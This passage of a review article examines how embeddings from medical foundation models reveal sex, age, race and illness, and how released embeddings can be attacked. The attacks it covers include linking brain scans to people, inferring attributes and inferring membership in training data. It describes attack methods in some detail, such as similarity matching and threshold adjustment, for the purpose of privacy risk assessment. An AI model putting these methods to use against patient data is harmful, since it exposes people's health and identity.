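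*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest probing study. It analysed 1.3 million tissue slides from 257,322 patients at Mount Sinai in New York, covering 25 organs. A slide is too large to embed whole, so a frozen self-supervised encoder turned each small tile into 384 numbers. A second network then learned how heavily to weight each of up to 100,000 tiles per case and combined them into a prediction. This second network is a more powerful classifier than an ordinary probe, but the encoder that produced the embeddings received no demographic labels for this task.

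The mean AUROC across organs was 0.828 for sex, 0.733 for age group and 0.662 for race. Sex was easiest to predict from stomach tissue (0.970) and the colon and rectum (0.965), age group from the breast (0.882), and race from the skin (0.793). The pancreas had the lowest AUROC for all three, at 0.594 for sex, 0.545 for age group and 0.526 for race. The tests for sex excluded the breast, prostate and female reproductive organs.

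The study does not establish which features the network used. For age, a plausible candidate is the gradual shrinking of the breast's milk-producing lobules. Pigment could explain the result for skin, but so could differences in who gets a biopsy and for what. The stomach result is harder to explain, and Chen and colleagues hypothesize that it reflects sex differences in types of stomach cancer and in how the stomach lining reacts to infection.

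Sex can also be predicted from brain scans, as *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* found with five encoders.

### Memorisation and patients in both splits

A probe with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so a high score might reflect the probe more than the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with a language model and trained probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The embeddings contain no pattern that explains random labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which label belongs to which word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

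selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

Their linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP scored about the same on the real labels (97.3%) but 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Since even the linear probe memorised a great deal, *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), a later study of CT Foundation embeddings, overstates its case when it says that linear classifiers detect demographic information without the risk of overfitting.

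Memorisation helped on the test data because most of the test words had also appeared in training. In medical imaging, the equivalent problem arises when one patient's images appear in both the training and test sets. If no patient is in both, memorised labels don't help on the test set, and a probe trained on random patient labels should score at chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small sequence models, shuffled labels between whole sequences, and its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% on a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. In a study that separates patients, a random-label test therefore mainly checks that the separation worked.

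Most of the image studies pass this check. Zheng and colleagues, Santos and colleagues, Shilova and colleagues and the CLIP study all kept each person's images on one side of the split, as did Chen and colleagues for sex and race. For age, Chen and colleagues split the data by case, because a patient's age changes between visits. One patient's biopsies could therefore be on both sides, often labelled with the same age group. Patients had an average of 1.27 cases each, so this affects a minority of cases, but it may have raised the age scores somewhat. Chen and colleagues' random-label control does not address the problem, because they applied it only when evaluating models they had already trained.

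Vargas Quiros and colleagues assigned each eye, rather than each person, to the training or test data, so a person's left eye could be in the training data and the right eye in the test data. Because a person's two eyes share a sex and an age, this could improve the test results of a probe that used the same split.

If no patient appears in both the training and test sets, a powerful probe that beats chance has found real information, but it may have been hard to extract. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures this difficulty by the length of the shortest message that could convey all the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. The message must also describe the probe, so a complicated probe makes it longer. This measure would be useful in the comparison of CLIP-type encoders, where MLP scores for sex are similar but linear scores range from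 0.59 to 0.98.

### Site, scanner and disease as stand-ins

Even when no patient appears in both the training and test sets, a probe can predict an attribute from something that is only correlated with it. Suppose a dataset comes from two hospitals of equal size, and women make up 70% of patients at one and 30% at the other. A probe that recognises only the hospital, perhaps from its scanner, will rank a random woman above a random man 49% of the time and tie them 42% of the time. Its AUROC for sex is therefore 0.49 + 0.42/2 = 0.70.

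Recognising hospitals is a much more plausible explanation for moderate scores than for very high ones. It could produce the 0.998 that Zheng and colleagues report for sex only if almost every hospital treated only men or only women. But fairly ordinary differences between groups of patients could produce the mean of 0.662 for race in tissue slides.

Gichoya and colleagues did the most to rule out such stand-ins. Networks trained on X-rays from one collection and tested on another still reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for identifying Black patients, in all six combinations of three collections. Performance also stayed high when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine. To test whether disease and body size could explain the results, the team tried to predict race without the images. Body mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses gave at most 0.61, and a model that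 combined age, sex, disease and body size gave 0.65. The image networks exceeded 0.95. They did about as well on patients whose X-rays showed no abnormality as on everyone else.

These checks concern networks trained to predict race. Banerjee and colleagues report the probe of the disease network, which scored 0.86, only on MIMIC-CXR, with no test at a second hospital.

Other kinds of scan can give different results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex carried over to another institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers concluded that the networks had predicted race through other characteristics that differed between the groups. The X-ray result therefore may not hold for other scans, or for embeddings.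 The CT study used a single trial, and the CLIP study trained and tested its probes on images from the same hospital system, so neither rules out that race was predicted through other characteristics.

Embeddings of retinal photographs can reveal which camera was used, so a probe may predict age partly from camera differences. This is unlikely to explain how well Shilova and colleagues' probe predicts age, because their photographs came from UK Biobank, which used one camera model.

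Pathology laboratories differ in how they stain and scan tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten public encoders and found that current models are not robust to differences between medical centers. Chen and colleagues reduced the risk by using a single health system that stains and scans its slides centrally, but they have not yet tested their models elsewhere.

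They examined disease more thoroughly. Diagnoses vary with age: women aged 20 to 34 account for only 10% of breast cases overall, but about 30% in a group dominated by fibroadenoma, a benign lump. A network could therefore estimate age partly by recognising the lump. To test this, they used a language model to extract diagnoses from pathology reports, grouped cases with similar diagnoses, and measured performance within each group. On average, the AUROC fell by only 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex.

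They also trained new models on small sets of cases with similar diagnoses, so that diagnosis would be less useful for telling patients apart. Compared with training on random sets, this lowered the AUROC by a further 0.017 for age, 0.013 for race and 0.005 for sex. The AUROC still reached 0.865 for sex in stomach tissue, 0.816 for age in breast tissue and 0.728 for race in skin. Broad diagnoses therefore explain little of the result. However, the groups came from the wording of reports, and cases in the same group can differ in severity, medical history and the reason for the biopsy.

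### Why deleting features fails

Santos and colleagues tested whether a hospital could remove most of the information about sex from an embedding by deleting a few of its numbers before sharing the rest. They measured how strongly each number influenced the probe's prediction, removed the most influential 10%, 20% or 50%, and trained a new probe on what was left. Even with half of the numbers gone, the AUROC for sex fell by less than 0.01, and the scores for age, ethnicity and insurance type barely changed.

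Testing whether deleting numbers from an embedding has removed information requires training a new probe. The old probe relies on the deleted numbers and will do badly without them, but an attacker can train another. The title of *Refit the Probe* makes the same point about language-model research, where a probe's failure after researchers remove one direction from a model's internal representation does not show that the information is gone.

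A simple model shows how information can be present when no single number seems to contain it. Suppose that an embedding has n numbers, that the average of each differs between men and women by δ standard deviations, and that the numbers otherwise vary independently along bell curves. The best weighted sum then has

AUROC = Φ(δ√n / √2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With the 512 numbers of BiomedCLIP, a tiny difference of δ = 0.077 is enough for an AUROC of 0.89, the score that Askari and Golnari obtained for sex. Any one number on its own would give only 0.52, barely better than a coin toss.

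Deleting half the numbers in this model would lower the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.81, a much larger drop than Santos and colleagues observed. Spreading the information thinly is therefore not enough to explain their result. The numbers must also overlap, so that those left behind repeat much of what the deleted ones contained. (A score very close to 1 would also fall less, because there is room for some loss before the ranking suffers.)

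In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) found this kind of overlap in encoders trained on ordinary photographs. One of these encoders, ResNet50, produces 2,048 numbers per image. On a task with ten categories of object, a linear probe using a random 20% of these numbers came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe using all of them. Different random selections did about equally well, so the information was not concentrated in a special subset. A random selection of k numbers also performed about as well as the k combinations of numbers that capture the most variation in the data. A large enough random selection therefore preserves most of the main ways in which images differ.

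The comparison of CLIP-type encoders supports the same conclusion for patient groups. The study averaged the embeddings separately for men and women, young and old patients, and Black and White patients, then compared the averages one number at a time. The differences were small and spread over many numbers. By contrast, a few numbers accounted for most of the difference between image and text embeddings, so deleting those numbers might remove most of that difference.

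Some of the redundancy is already in the images. Banerjee and colleagues divided chest X-rays into a grid of nine squares and trained networks to distinguish White patients from others. Blanking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks given only one square reached 0.75 to 0.88 for eight of the nine positions and 0.60 for the bottom middle. An encoder can therefore pick up information about race from many parts of the chest.

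Deleting features may also do harm. Nanda and colleagues warn that using only part of an embedding can widen the differences in accuracy between categories. Their categories were objects in photographs, but if the same happens with diagnoses, a hospital that deletes features could make its models worse at recognising some illnesses without making sex any harder to predict.

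## Probing studies of body signals, voice and text

People who never have a scan still produce data that an encoder can turn into embeddings, such as pulse recordings from watches, step counts from phones and software summaries of hospital notes. Health status is the most sensitive attribute in much of this data, because embeddings could reveal a diagnosis that the company holding the sensor recordings often doesn't have on file. In Apple's study, pulse embeddings predicted the use of some medicines better than age, sex and other basic facts did. Newer models cover more kinds of sensor and many more illnesses, and their developers present disease prediction as the main benefit.

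### Disease prediction from sleep, beds, steps and the pulse

*A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues, 2026) trained SleepFM on 585,000 hours of overnight recordings of brain activity, heartbeat, muscle activity and breathing from about 65,000 people. *BCG-FM* (Kjaer, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a bed sensor that picks up the small movements caused by each heartbeat and breath. Eight Sleep, which employs the authors, makes the beds. *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction* (Wu, Zhu and Xu, 2026) trained StepFM on step counts alone. *AnyPPG* (Nie, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trained a pulse encoder to match each ten-second pulse segment with the electrocardiogram recorded at the same time.

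| Model | Recording | Encoder frozen for disease prediction? | AUROC without age or sex as inputs | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepFM | One night in a sleep laboratory | Yes | 0.71 on average over 14 disease categories | 0.66 from age, sex, BMI and race |
| BCG-FM | Several nights in bed | Yes | 0.678 on average over 15 conditions | 0.637 from age, sex and BMI |
| StepFM | One week of steps | Yes | 0.732 on average over 21 conditions | 0.707 from hand-made step statistics |
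| AnyPPG | Ten-second pulse segments | No | At least 0.70 for 307 of 1,468 conditions | Beats age, sex and race for 57% of conditions |

SleepFM predicts 130 of the 1,041 conditions tested from one night's sleep with a concordance index of at least 0.75. This index is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient diagnosed first, so 0.5 is chance. Thapa and colleagues linked sleep recordings from Stanford to hospital diagnosis codes, and counted an illness only if its first code came more than seven days after the recording. They tested the model on 5,019 people. The index was 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause and 0.80 for heart failure.

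The model behind these figures also used each patient's age and sex, and sex alone is very informative about some illnesses. SleepFM's AUROC for prostate cancer was 0.90. If half of the patients are women, a model given only sex will rank every man with prostate cancer above every woman and tie him with every other man, so its AUROC will be 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75.

The team also trained a version without age and sex, which is a better test of the embeddings. This version scored 0.73 for blood disorders, against 0.64 for a model that used only age, sex, BMI and race. The scores were 0.70 against 0.62 for neurological illnesses and 0.72 against 0.66 for mental disorders. For cancers both models scored 0.73, although combining the embeddings with age and sex raised the score to 0.76. Sleep embeddings therefore contain health information beyond age, sex, BMI and race, but the count of 130 conditions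 does not measure how much.

"Future disease" may also be the wrong term for some cases. Most people in the training data were patients whose doctors had referred them for a sleep study, and some may already have had an illness that Stanford recorded only later. For those patients, the model would have detected an existing illness.

Kjaer and colleagues made the most useful comparison. They averaged each user's frozen embeddings over several nights and trained linear probes to predict 15 conditions that users had reported in a survey. They tested the probes with only basic facts about the user, only the embeddings, and both.

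| Condition | Age, sex and BMI | Embeddings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.786 | 0.853 | 0.852 |
| High blood pressure | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.810 |
| Sleep apnoea | 0.751 | 0.778 | 0.792 |
| Heart conditions | 0.669 | 0.726 | 0.734 |
| Insomnia | 0.564 | 0.617 | 0.621 |
| Hot flashes | 0.594 | 0.641 | 0.671 |
| Thyroid disorder | 0.694 | 0.659 | 0.680 |
| Irregular heartbeat | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.464 |

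Combining the embeddings with age, sex and BMI gave better results than age, sex and BMI alone for 13 of the 15 conditions, by 0.047 on average. Adding these three variables to the embeddings made little difference for most conditions, presumably because the embeddings already encode much of the same information. A linear probe could estimate age from the embeddings with a mean error of 3.8 years.

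Two rows in the table look odd. All three scores for irregular heartbeat are slightly below chance, although a heartbeat sensor should be good at detecting it. Averaging over many nights may hide occasional irregularities, or the survey answers may be poor. The baseline for hot flashes is also surprisingly low, since age and sex should predict menopause, a common cause. Perhaps only women were asked about hot flashes, or the baseline could not represent a risk that peaks in middle age. If the baseline was too weak, the gain from the embeddings is smaller than it appears.

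Nie and colleagues retrained AnyPPG's whole encoder on diagnosis codes before testing it on 15,759 other patients, so their disease results show what a pulse recording contains, not what a released embedding would reveal. The retrained model scored 0.84 for congestive heart failure, 0.81 for dementia and 0.77 for Parkinson's disease. It beat a model using age, sex and race for 843 conditions but not for the other 625. The pulse also reflects age, so for some of the 843 the retrained model may only have made better use of age. A combined model, like the one in the bed study, would have helped to show whether it was also detecting signs of disease. Nie and colleagues froze the encoder for some simpler tasks, where it estimated age with a mean error of 6.08 years and detected atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with an AUROC of 0.69.

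Wu and colleagues did not compare StepFM with predictions from age and sex. This is a serious gap, because older people tend to walk less and to have more of the illnesses it predicts. StepFM scored 0.832 for heart failure and 0.743 for cancer. In Apple's study, predictions from basic facts and heart rate scored 0.776 and 0.802 for the same illnesses. The participants differed, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they show how much of StepFM's performance age could explain.

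The encoder also improved little on simpler methods. Logistic regression on 99 hand-made statistics, such as daily totals and the regularity of active hours, came within 0.025 of StepFM. Anyone with a week of someone's step counts could therefore make similar predictions without a foundation model. Step counts may reveal less than raw motion data, but even a single day of them gave an average AUROC of 0.693 across the 21 conditions. That result is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' description of step data as "inherently privacy-preserving".

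### The same prediction with and without consent

About 47% of the people who answered Eight Sleep's survey left the question about existing conditions blank. Kjaer and colleagues evaluated their probes only on users who had completed it, but the same probes would run just as well on everyone else's embeddings. A user who asked for the result might learn that they should be tested for sleep apnoea. The AUROC would be the same if the company ran the probe without asking, but the company would then be guessing at something the user had not told it.

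As a rough calculation, suppose that 5% of such a company's users have diabetes, and that the scores of people with and without it follow bell curves of equal width. Using the embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.853, the company could flag 77% of the users with diabetes along with 23% of the others, and about one flagged user in seven would have the illness. Using only age, sex and BMI, with an AUROC of 0.786, about one in nine would. The embeddings would improve the guess only moderately for a company that already knew these basic facts. They would matter more to a company that did not, which would otherwise know only the overall rate of one user in 20.

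### Sex and age in speech embeddings

A speech encoder has a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers for every fraction of a second of a recording. Averaging these over a clip gives one embedding per layer, so researchers can test which layer makes an attribute easiest to predict. *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025) did this for 11 models, including versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. These models all learn from unlabelled speech, largely through masked training.

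MLP probes on the best layer of each model identified the speaker's gender with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. The test set had only 200 clips, but accuracy on about 23,600 validation clips was similar, at 98.8% to 99.4%. A more serious weakness is that the same speakers appear in the training and test data. Other probes in the study identified the speaker of a test clip with 75% to 99.5% accuracy, so the gender probes' accuracy might partly come from recognising speakers in the training data.

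In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) avoided this problem by testing linear probes on speakers absent from the training data. They used clips from Common Voice, a public collection in which volunteers supply both the recordings and the labels. The table gives each model's best macro-F1 score (the F1 score averaged over the classes with equal weight) and, in brackets, which of the 24 layers produced it.

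| Attribute | Whisper | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.941 (9) | 0.939 (12) | 0.924 (10) | 0.500 |
| Age, in five bands from teens to fifties | 0.397 (13) | 0.375 (8) | 0.354 (6) | 0.199 |
| Accent, in five groups | 0.696 (17) | 0.649 (13) | 0.544 (11) | 0.190 |

These models are not purely self-supervised. Whisper learned from transcribed speech, and this study's versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 had further training as speech recognisers. But the study of 11 models used purely self-supervised encoders, and this study used unfamiliar speakers, so each makes up for the other's main weakness. Together they leave little doubt that speech embeddings encode sex.

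Age is much harder to predict. The probes did better than chance but often predicted the wrong age band, perhaps because adult voices change little from one decade to the next. Bourrel and colleagues also padded short clips with silence and included the silence in the average, which may have lowered the scores. Each embedding came from one clip, whereas the body-signal models had a night or a week of data per person. An attacker with many clips of one speaker might do better.

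Information about the speaker tends to be easiest to read in the early and middle layers. *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features* (2026) found that most of the characteristics it examined correlated best with layers 1 to 10 of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. Chiu and colleagues found that the best layer for gender was between the third and the seventh in 10 of their 11 models, and was the nineteenth in the other, the larger wav2vec 2.0. The gender probes remained accurate at every layer, so a company could not hide a speaker's sex by releasing only the last one.

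Neither Chiu and colleagues nor Bourrel and colleagues probed for illness. Parkinson's disease and depression can both affect speech, but a high score for sex is not evidence that an embedding reveals either condition. The nearest attribute in the two studies is emotion, for which validation accuracy was 92% to 96%. These figures may overstate how well the embeddings reveal emotion, because about 84% of the data came from two general speech collections in which every clip is labelled "neutral". The other clips came from separate collections of emotional speech, so a probe could also have gained accuracy by recognising recording differences between the collections.

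### Race in the vectors of a clinical summariser

Clinical text, unlike the other data, usually states the patient's illnesses outright, so it is more interesting to test whether its embeddings also reveal attributes that the note does not state. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a language model that summarizes patients' hospital stays from their discharge notes. A hospital might keep the model's internal vectors for searching, monitoring or auditing, and let analysts use them without access to the notes.

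The researchers tested two vectors from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The last-token vector is the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, just before it starts generating text. The mean-pooled vector is the average of the model's internal states over the whole prompt, and resembles the embeddings that search systems often use. Neither the prompt nor the vectors included the patient's recorded race as a separate field.

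The notes came from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC X-rays. The team split them by patient and drew equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and other patients, with 20,000 notes for training the probes and 2,500 for testing. Chance accuracy was therefore 0.20, and a probe could not score well by predicting White for every patient, as it could in the chest CT study.

Linear and MLP probes predicted patients' race from the last-token vector with an accuracy of only about 0.21 to 0.24, where chance is about 0.20. With the mean-pooled vector, the linear probe reached about 0.32. Liu and colleagues suggest that the mean-pooled vector may do better because clues to race are spread over many words and averaging collects them.

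The written summaries revealed at least as much about race as either vector. A language model trained to predict race from the summaries had an accuracy of 0.306, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.335. Fewer than 1% of the summaries named a racial or ethnic group, so explicit mentions cannot explain these accuracies. Summaries written by the hospital's doctors gave almost the same results, at 0.298 and 0.328. The clues are probably in the clinical content, such as illnesses, medicines and social history. An analyst who can already read the summaries may therefore learn little more about race from the vectors, although the study did not test the two together.

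Balanced classes are good for measuring how much a vector reveals, but they do not show how well an attacker would do in practice. White patients made up 72% of the full dataset, so an attacker who always guessed "White" would usually be right without using a vector.

Liu and colleagues then tried to remove the information. Telling the model to stay neutral about race barely changed the probes' accuracy, and it led the model to use words such as "race" in 46% of its summaries. Their own method trains the summariser against a classifier that predicts race from the last-token vector. This lowered the probes' accuracy to 0.203 and 0.206, which is indistinguishable from chance, and the summaries remained useful. However, a linear probe on the same model's mean-pooled vector still reached about 0.32. When the team trained against that vector instead, the lowest accuracy was 0.308. A test of one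 vector therefore cannot show that another vector from the same model is safe to release.

The result for recorded gender was much stronger. On a balanced test with a chance accuracy of 0.50, a linear probe reached 0.769 with the last-token vector and 0.997 with the mean-pooled one. However, the dataset included only notes with a section headed "Sex", and clinical notes frequently use "he" and "she", so the probe was probably recovering something the notes state plainly. This still discloses the patient's gender if the analyst has no right to read the notes, but it is different from inferring an unstated attribute.

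All of this evidence comes from one hospital. The last-token results were similar with a second language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, and with a differently assembled dataset from the same hospital's records.

### Comparing attributes when the labels differ

Sex is easy to predict from a short speech clip or a mean-pooled note vector, but SleepFM reached an AUROC of only 0.86 from a whole night of recordings. Apple's pulse encoder did far better with a much simpler signal, perhaps because it was trained to match a person's recordings from different days. SleepFM was trained to match different signals from the same night. Those signals share the timing of every breath and heartbeat, so sex is a less useful cue for matching them.

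Age shows the opposite pattern, with much better results from body signals than from voice. Comparing average errors can be misleading here. The best head for BCG-FM had an average error of 3.26 years and SleepFM had 7.33 years, but they explained almost the same share of the variation in age (78% and 77%). The BCG-FM study tested healthy adults aged 18 to 70, while the SleepFM recordings covered small children to people in their nineties, which leaves far more room for large errors.

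Illness is harder to predict than sex or age in most of these studies, but poor labels make it look harder than it is. Suppose that a share k of the people recorded as ill are in fact healthy, that a share m of those recorded as healthy are in fact ill, and that these errors are random. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5)(1 − k − m).

Sleep apnoea often goes undiagnosed, so the published AUROC of 0.778 may understate how much the embeddings reveal about it. If 15% of the bed users who did not report apnoea had it anyway, and everyone who reported it was right, the true AUROC would be about 0.83.

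Non-random errors can have the opposite effect. People with good access to doctors receive more diagnoses, so a probe may partly learn who gets diagnosed. This problem could affect StepFM's main test and the bed study, which both relied on self-reported health, and SleepFM, which used hospital codes.

Two of the encoders were also trained on many of the test participants' recordings, though not on information about their illnesses. In the bed study, the encoder's training data included the people in the disease test. StepFM was trained on data from about 14,000 of the 14,693 people whose survey data supplied its main results. Its average AUROC fell to 0.684 on an earlier survey with different participants. Those participants wore the sensor at the waist instead of the wrist, and the test covered 19 conditions instead of 21, so the overlap between training and test participants may account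 for only part of the drop. The smallest tests deserve little weight. For example, StepFM's AUROC of 0.789 for anxiety comes from only 72 people.

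## Attack studies on released embeddings

Probing studies train a classifier on thousands of labelled embeddings, usually from the same dataset as the people in the test. An attacker has to obtain such examples first, and may want something other than a label, such as a name. The success of an attack therefore depends on the data the attacker already has.

### Five attacks and what they require

Attribute inference means predicting a withheld characteristic of a person from their embedding. It works like a probe, except that the attacker must find people with known attributes to use as training data. Linkage means recognising that two records belong to the same person, and it becomes re-identification when one record has a name attached. Membership inference means working out whether a model's training data included a person's record. Reconstruction means recovering the input, such as the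 text of a note, from its embedding.

| Attack | What the attacker learns | What the attacker typically needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | A withheld characteristic, such as sex or an illness | The person's embedding, and labelled embeddings of other people from the same encoder |
| Linkage | That two records belong to one person | The person's embedding, another record of that person, and the encoder |
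| Re-identification | Who the person is | The same as for linkage, with a name on the other record |
| Membership inference | That a person's record was in a training set | The person's record, the model's output for it, and a way to tell how outputs differ for members |
| Reconstruction | The original input, or part of it | The person's embedding, the encoder, and similar inputs for training a decoder |

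Many encoders are public, so the other records are usually harder to get than the encoder. A hospital in a shared project has plenty of them, but an outsider who finds a leaked file may have none.

Membership inference threatens only people whose data was used to train the model. The other attacks can work on anyone whose data the encoder has processed, including patients scanned years after training ended.

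### Matching brain scans to people

Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues tested linkage and attribute inference on the same embeddings in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*. In their scenario, a hospital releases embeddings of its brain scans without the scans, names or labels. The attacker knows the encoder and has other brain scans, including some of the same patients, perhaps from a clinic they also visited. The attacker embeds these scans and looks for the closest match to each released embedding.

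The researchers used two collections of repeated scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. OASIS-2 covers 150 people with two to five sessions each, at least a year apart. MIRIAD covers 69 people and 708 scans, with follow-ups from two weeks to two years apart. They treated each scan in turn as the released one and gave the attacker all the others in that collection. Linkage succeeded if the most similar scan came from the same person. They also trained a classifier to predict sex from some people's embeddings and tested it on other people's. The table gives the classifier's balanced accuracy, which would be 50% for random guessing.

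| Encoder and its training | Linkage, OASIS-2 | Linkage, MIRIAD | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL (contrastive, guided by anatomy and age) | 92.1% | 99.7% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR (contrastive) | 66.5% | 97.9% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL (contrastive) | 57.6% | 98.2% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO-ViT (self-distillation on everyday images) | 82.4% | 98.7% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
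| SAM-Med3D (supervised outlining of organs) | 13.9% | 89.6% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Random guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

Brain anatomy is distinctive, so an encoder that describes it well also describes whose brain it is, even though none of these encoders learned to recognise people. Fifteen hand-made anatomical measurements, used without an encoder, linked 75.0% of the OASIS-2 scans and 99.9% of the MIRIAD scans. Three measurements that had guided AnatCL's training linked scans almost as well on their own as its full embedding did.

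Attack success also depends on the number of scans per person. MIRIAD has about ten, and the attack needs only one close match. When Bajar and colleagues kept only two to five per person, success fell from 89.6% to 62.5% with SAM-Med3D but stayed above 91% with the other four encoders. They also calculated a linkability score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well similarity separates same-person pairs from different-person pairs. SAM-Med3D's score barely changed, from 0.51 to 0.52. The embeddings were as distinctive as before, but the attacker had fewer chances to find a match. A hospital with repeat scans can calculate the same score before releasing embeddings.

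The test favoured the attacker in two ways. Every scan had a match in the collection, whereas a real attacker often wouldn't know whether the person was in it. The attacker also had to search only 150 people or fewer, and the study doesn't measure how success would fall in a collection of many thousands. However, an attacker could exceed the reported percentages, which come from one measure of similarity, the Canberra distance. This measure adds up the proportional differences between corresponding numbers in two embeddings. Cosine similarity raised the success rate for Brain-MRI-SSL on OASIS-2 from 57.6% to 64.6%, and an attacker could try both measures.

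### The objection about near-identical images

Linkage can also succeed because two images from one session are so similar that nearly any comparison would match them. Bajar and colleagues describe a dispute centred on this problem. Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues reported in 2025 that features from frozen medical foundation models could retrieve a patient's other images from collections of retinal photographs, retinal cross-sections and chest X-rays. Engelmann, Wagner and colleagues replied in 2026 that near-identical images, not foundation models, explained the result.

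Even if the reply is right, the images can still be linked, but whether it is right affects which attackers a hospital should worry about. Someone who holds a second image from the same session probably took it from the hospital's own files. An outsider is more likely to have an image from another year and another machine, and a result that depends on near-copies would be weak evidence of that person's chances of linking it.

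The MIRIAD scores may have the same problem. Participants had up to 12 scans over at most nine visits, so some scans must come from the same visit, and the researchers removed only the released scan from the attacker's collection. The OASIS-2 scores are better evidence because the sessions were at least a year apart, so AnatCL's 92.1% on that dataset cannot come from matching two images from one session. Consistent scanning and processing within one project could still raise the score, and the researchers did not test linkage between hospitals.

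Training an encoder specifically to re-identify patients is a stronger test of what the images contain. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays showed the same person, using a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The network reached an AUROC of 0.994, so chest X-rays contain enough information to recognise people. The result doesn't show how much of that information remains in the embedding of an encoder trained for something else.

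*Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines attacks that use a released image-text model to match images with written reports rather than with other images. Such models were trained to do nearly the same task.

Rui Santos and colleagues are less worried. In a 2026 commentary, described in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, they accept that foundation models may retain biometric information but argue that several factors limit re-identification in practice. One obvious limit is that re-identifying someone requires a second, named record of the same person. This protects much better against strangers than against insurers or other hospitals, which routinely hold such records.

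### Inferring sex with labels from elsewhere

The brain encoders ranked quite differently on linkage and sex inference. AnatCL's embeddings were the easiest to link and revealed the least about sex. SAM-Med3D's were the hardest to link but among the more revealing about sex, even though its developers had trained it with labels for an unrelated task. A hospital that chose an encoder for its low linkage score could therefore release more information about sex.

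The highest scores for predicting sex assume that the attacker has labelled embeddings from the same collection. When Bajar and colleagues trained the classifier on one collection and tested it on the other, most of the scores fell sharply. The score for Brain-MRI-SSL dropped from above 90% to 50.3% when they trained on OASIS-2 and tested on MIRIAD, and to 63.5% in the other direction. Only SAM-Med3D still scored well, at 81.0% and 78.6%.

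This result is weaker evidence of privacy for the other four encoders than it looks, because balanced accuracy depends on the classifier's threshold for choosing between male and female, while AUROC does not. On MIRIAD, 3D-Neuro-SimCLR had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% and an average precision of 27.6%, the same figures that a classifier would produce by calling every patient female. OASIS-2 scans had been aligned and stripped of the skull before release and MIRIAD scans had not, which could easily shift every score in one direction. If the ranking of patients survived the shift, an attacker could recover much of the accuracy by assuming that about half the patients were women and moving the threshold to match. The study doesn't report the AUROCs that would show whether the ranking survived.

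### Who was in the training data

Knowing that someone's data was used to train a model matters when the training group itself is sensitive. It reveals that the person had cancer if the model was trained on cancer patients to predict their response to a drug, but reveals little if the model was trained on X-rays from all the patients of a large hospital.

*Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) tests whether embeddings reveal who was in an encoder's training data. It covers two contrastive and two masked-reconstruction encoders, each trained separately on five public collections of heart recordings. The attacker can see embeddings and already knows some of the people in the training data. For a new person, the attacker averages the embeddings of their recordings and measures the distance from that average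 to the five nearest known members. The attacker treats a short distance as a sign that the person was also in the training data.

The attack on the contrastive encoders reached an AUROC of 1.00 on two collections and 0.66 to 0.75 on the other three. On the masked encoders, it reached 0.51 to 0.75. Withholding the embeddings would not have removed the risk. An attacker who saw only how accurately one masked encoder reconstructed a recording reached 0.94, compared with 0.75 from its embeddings.

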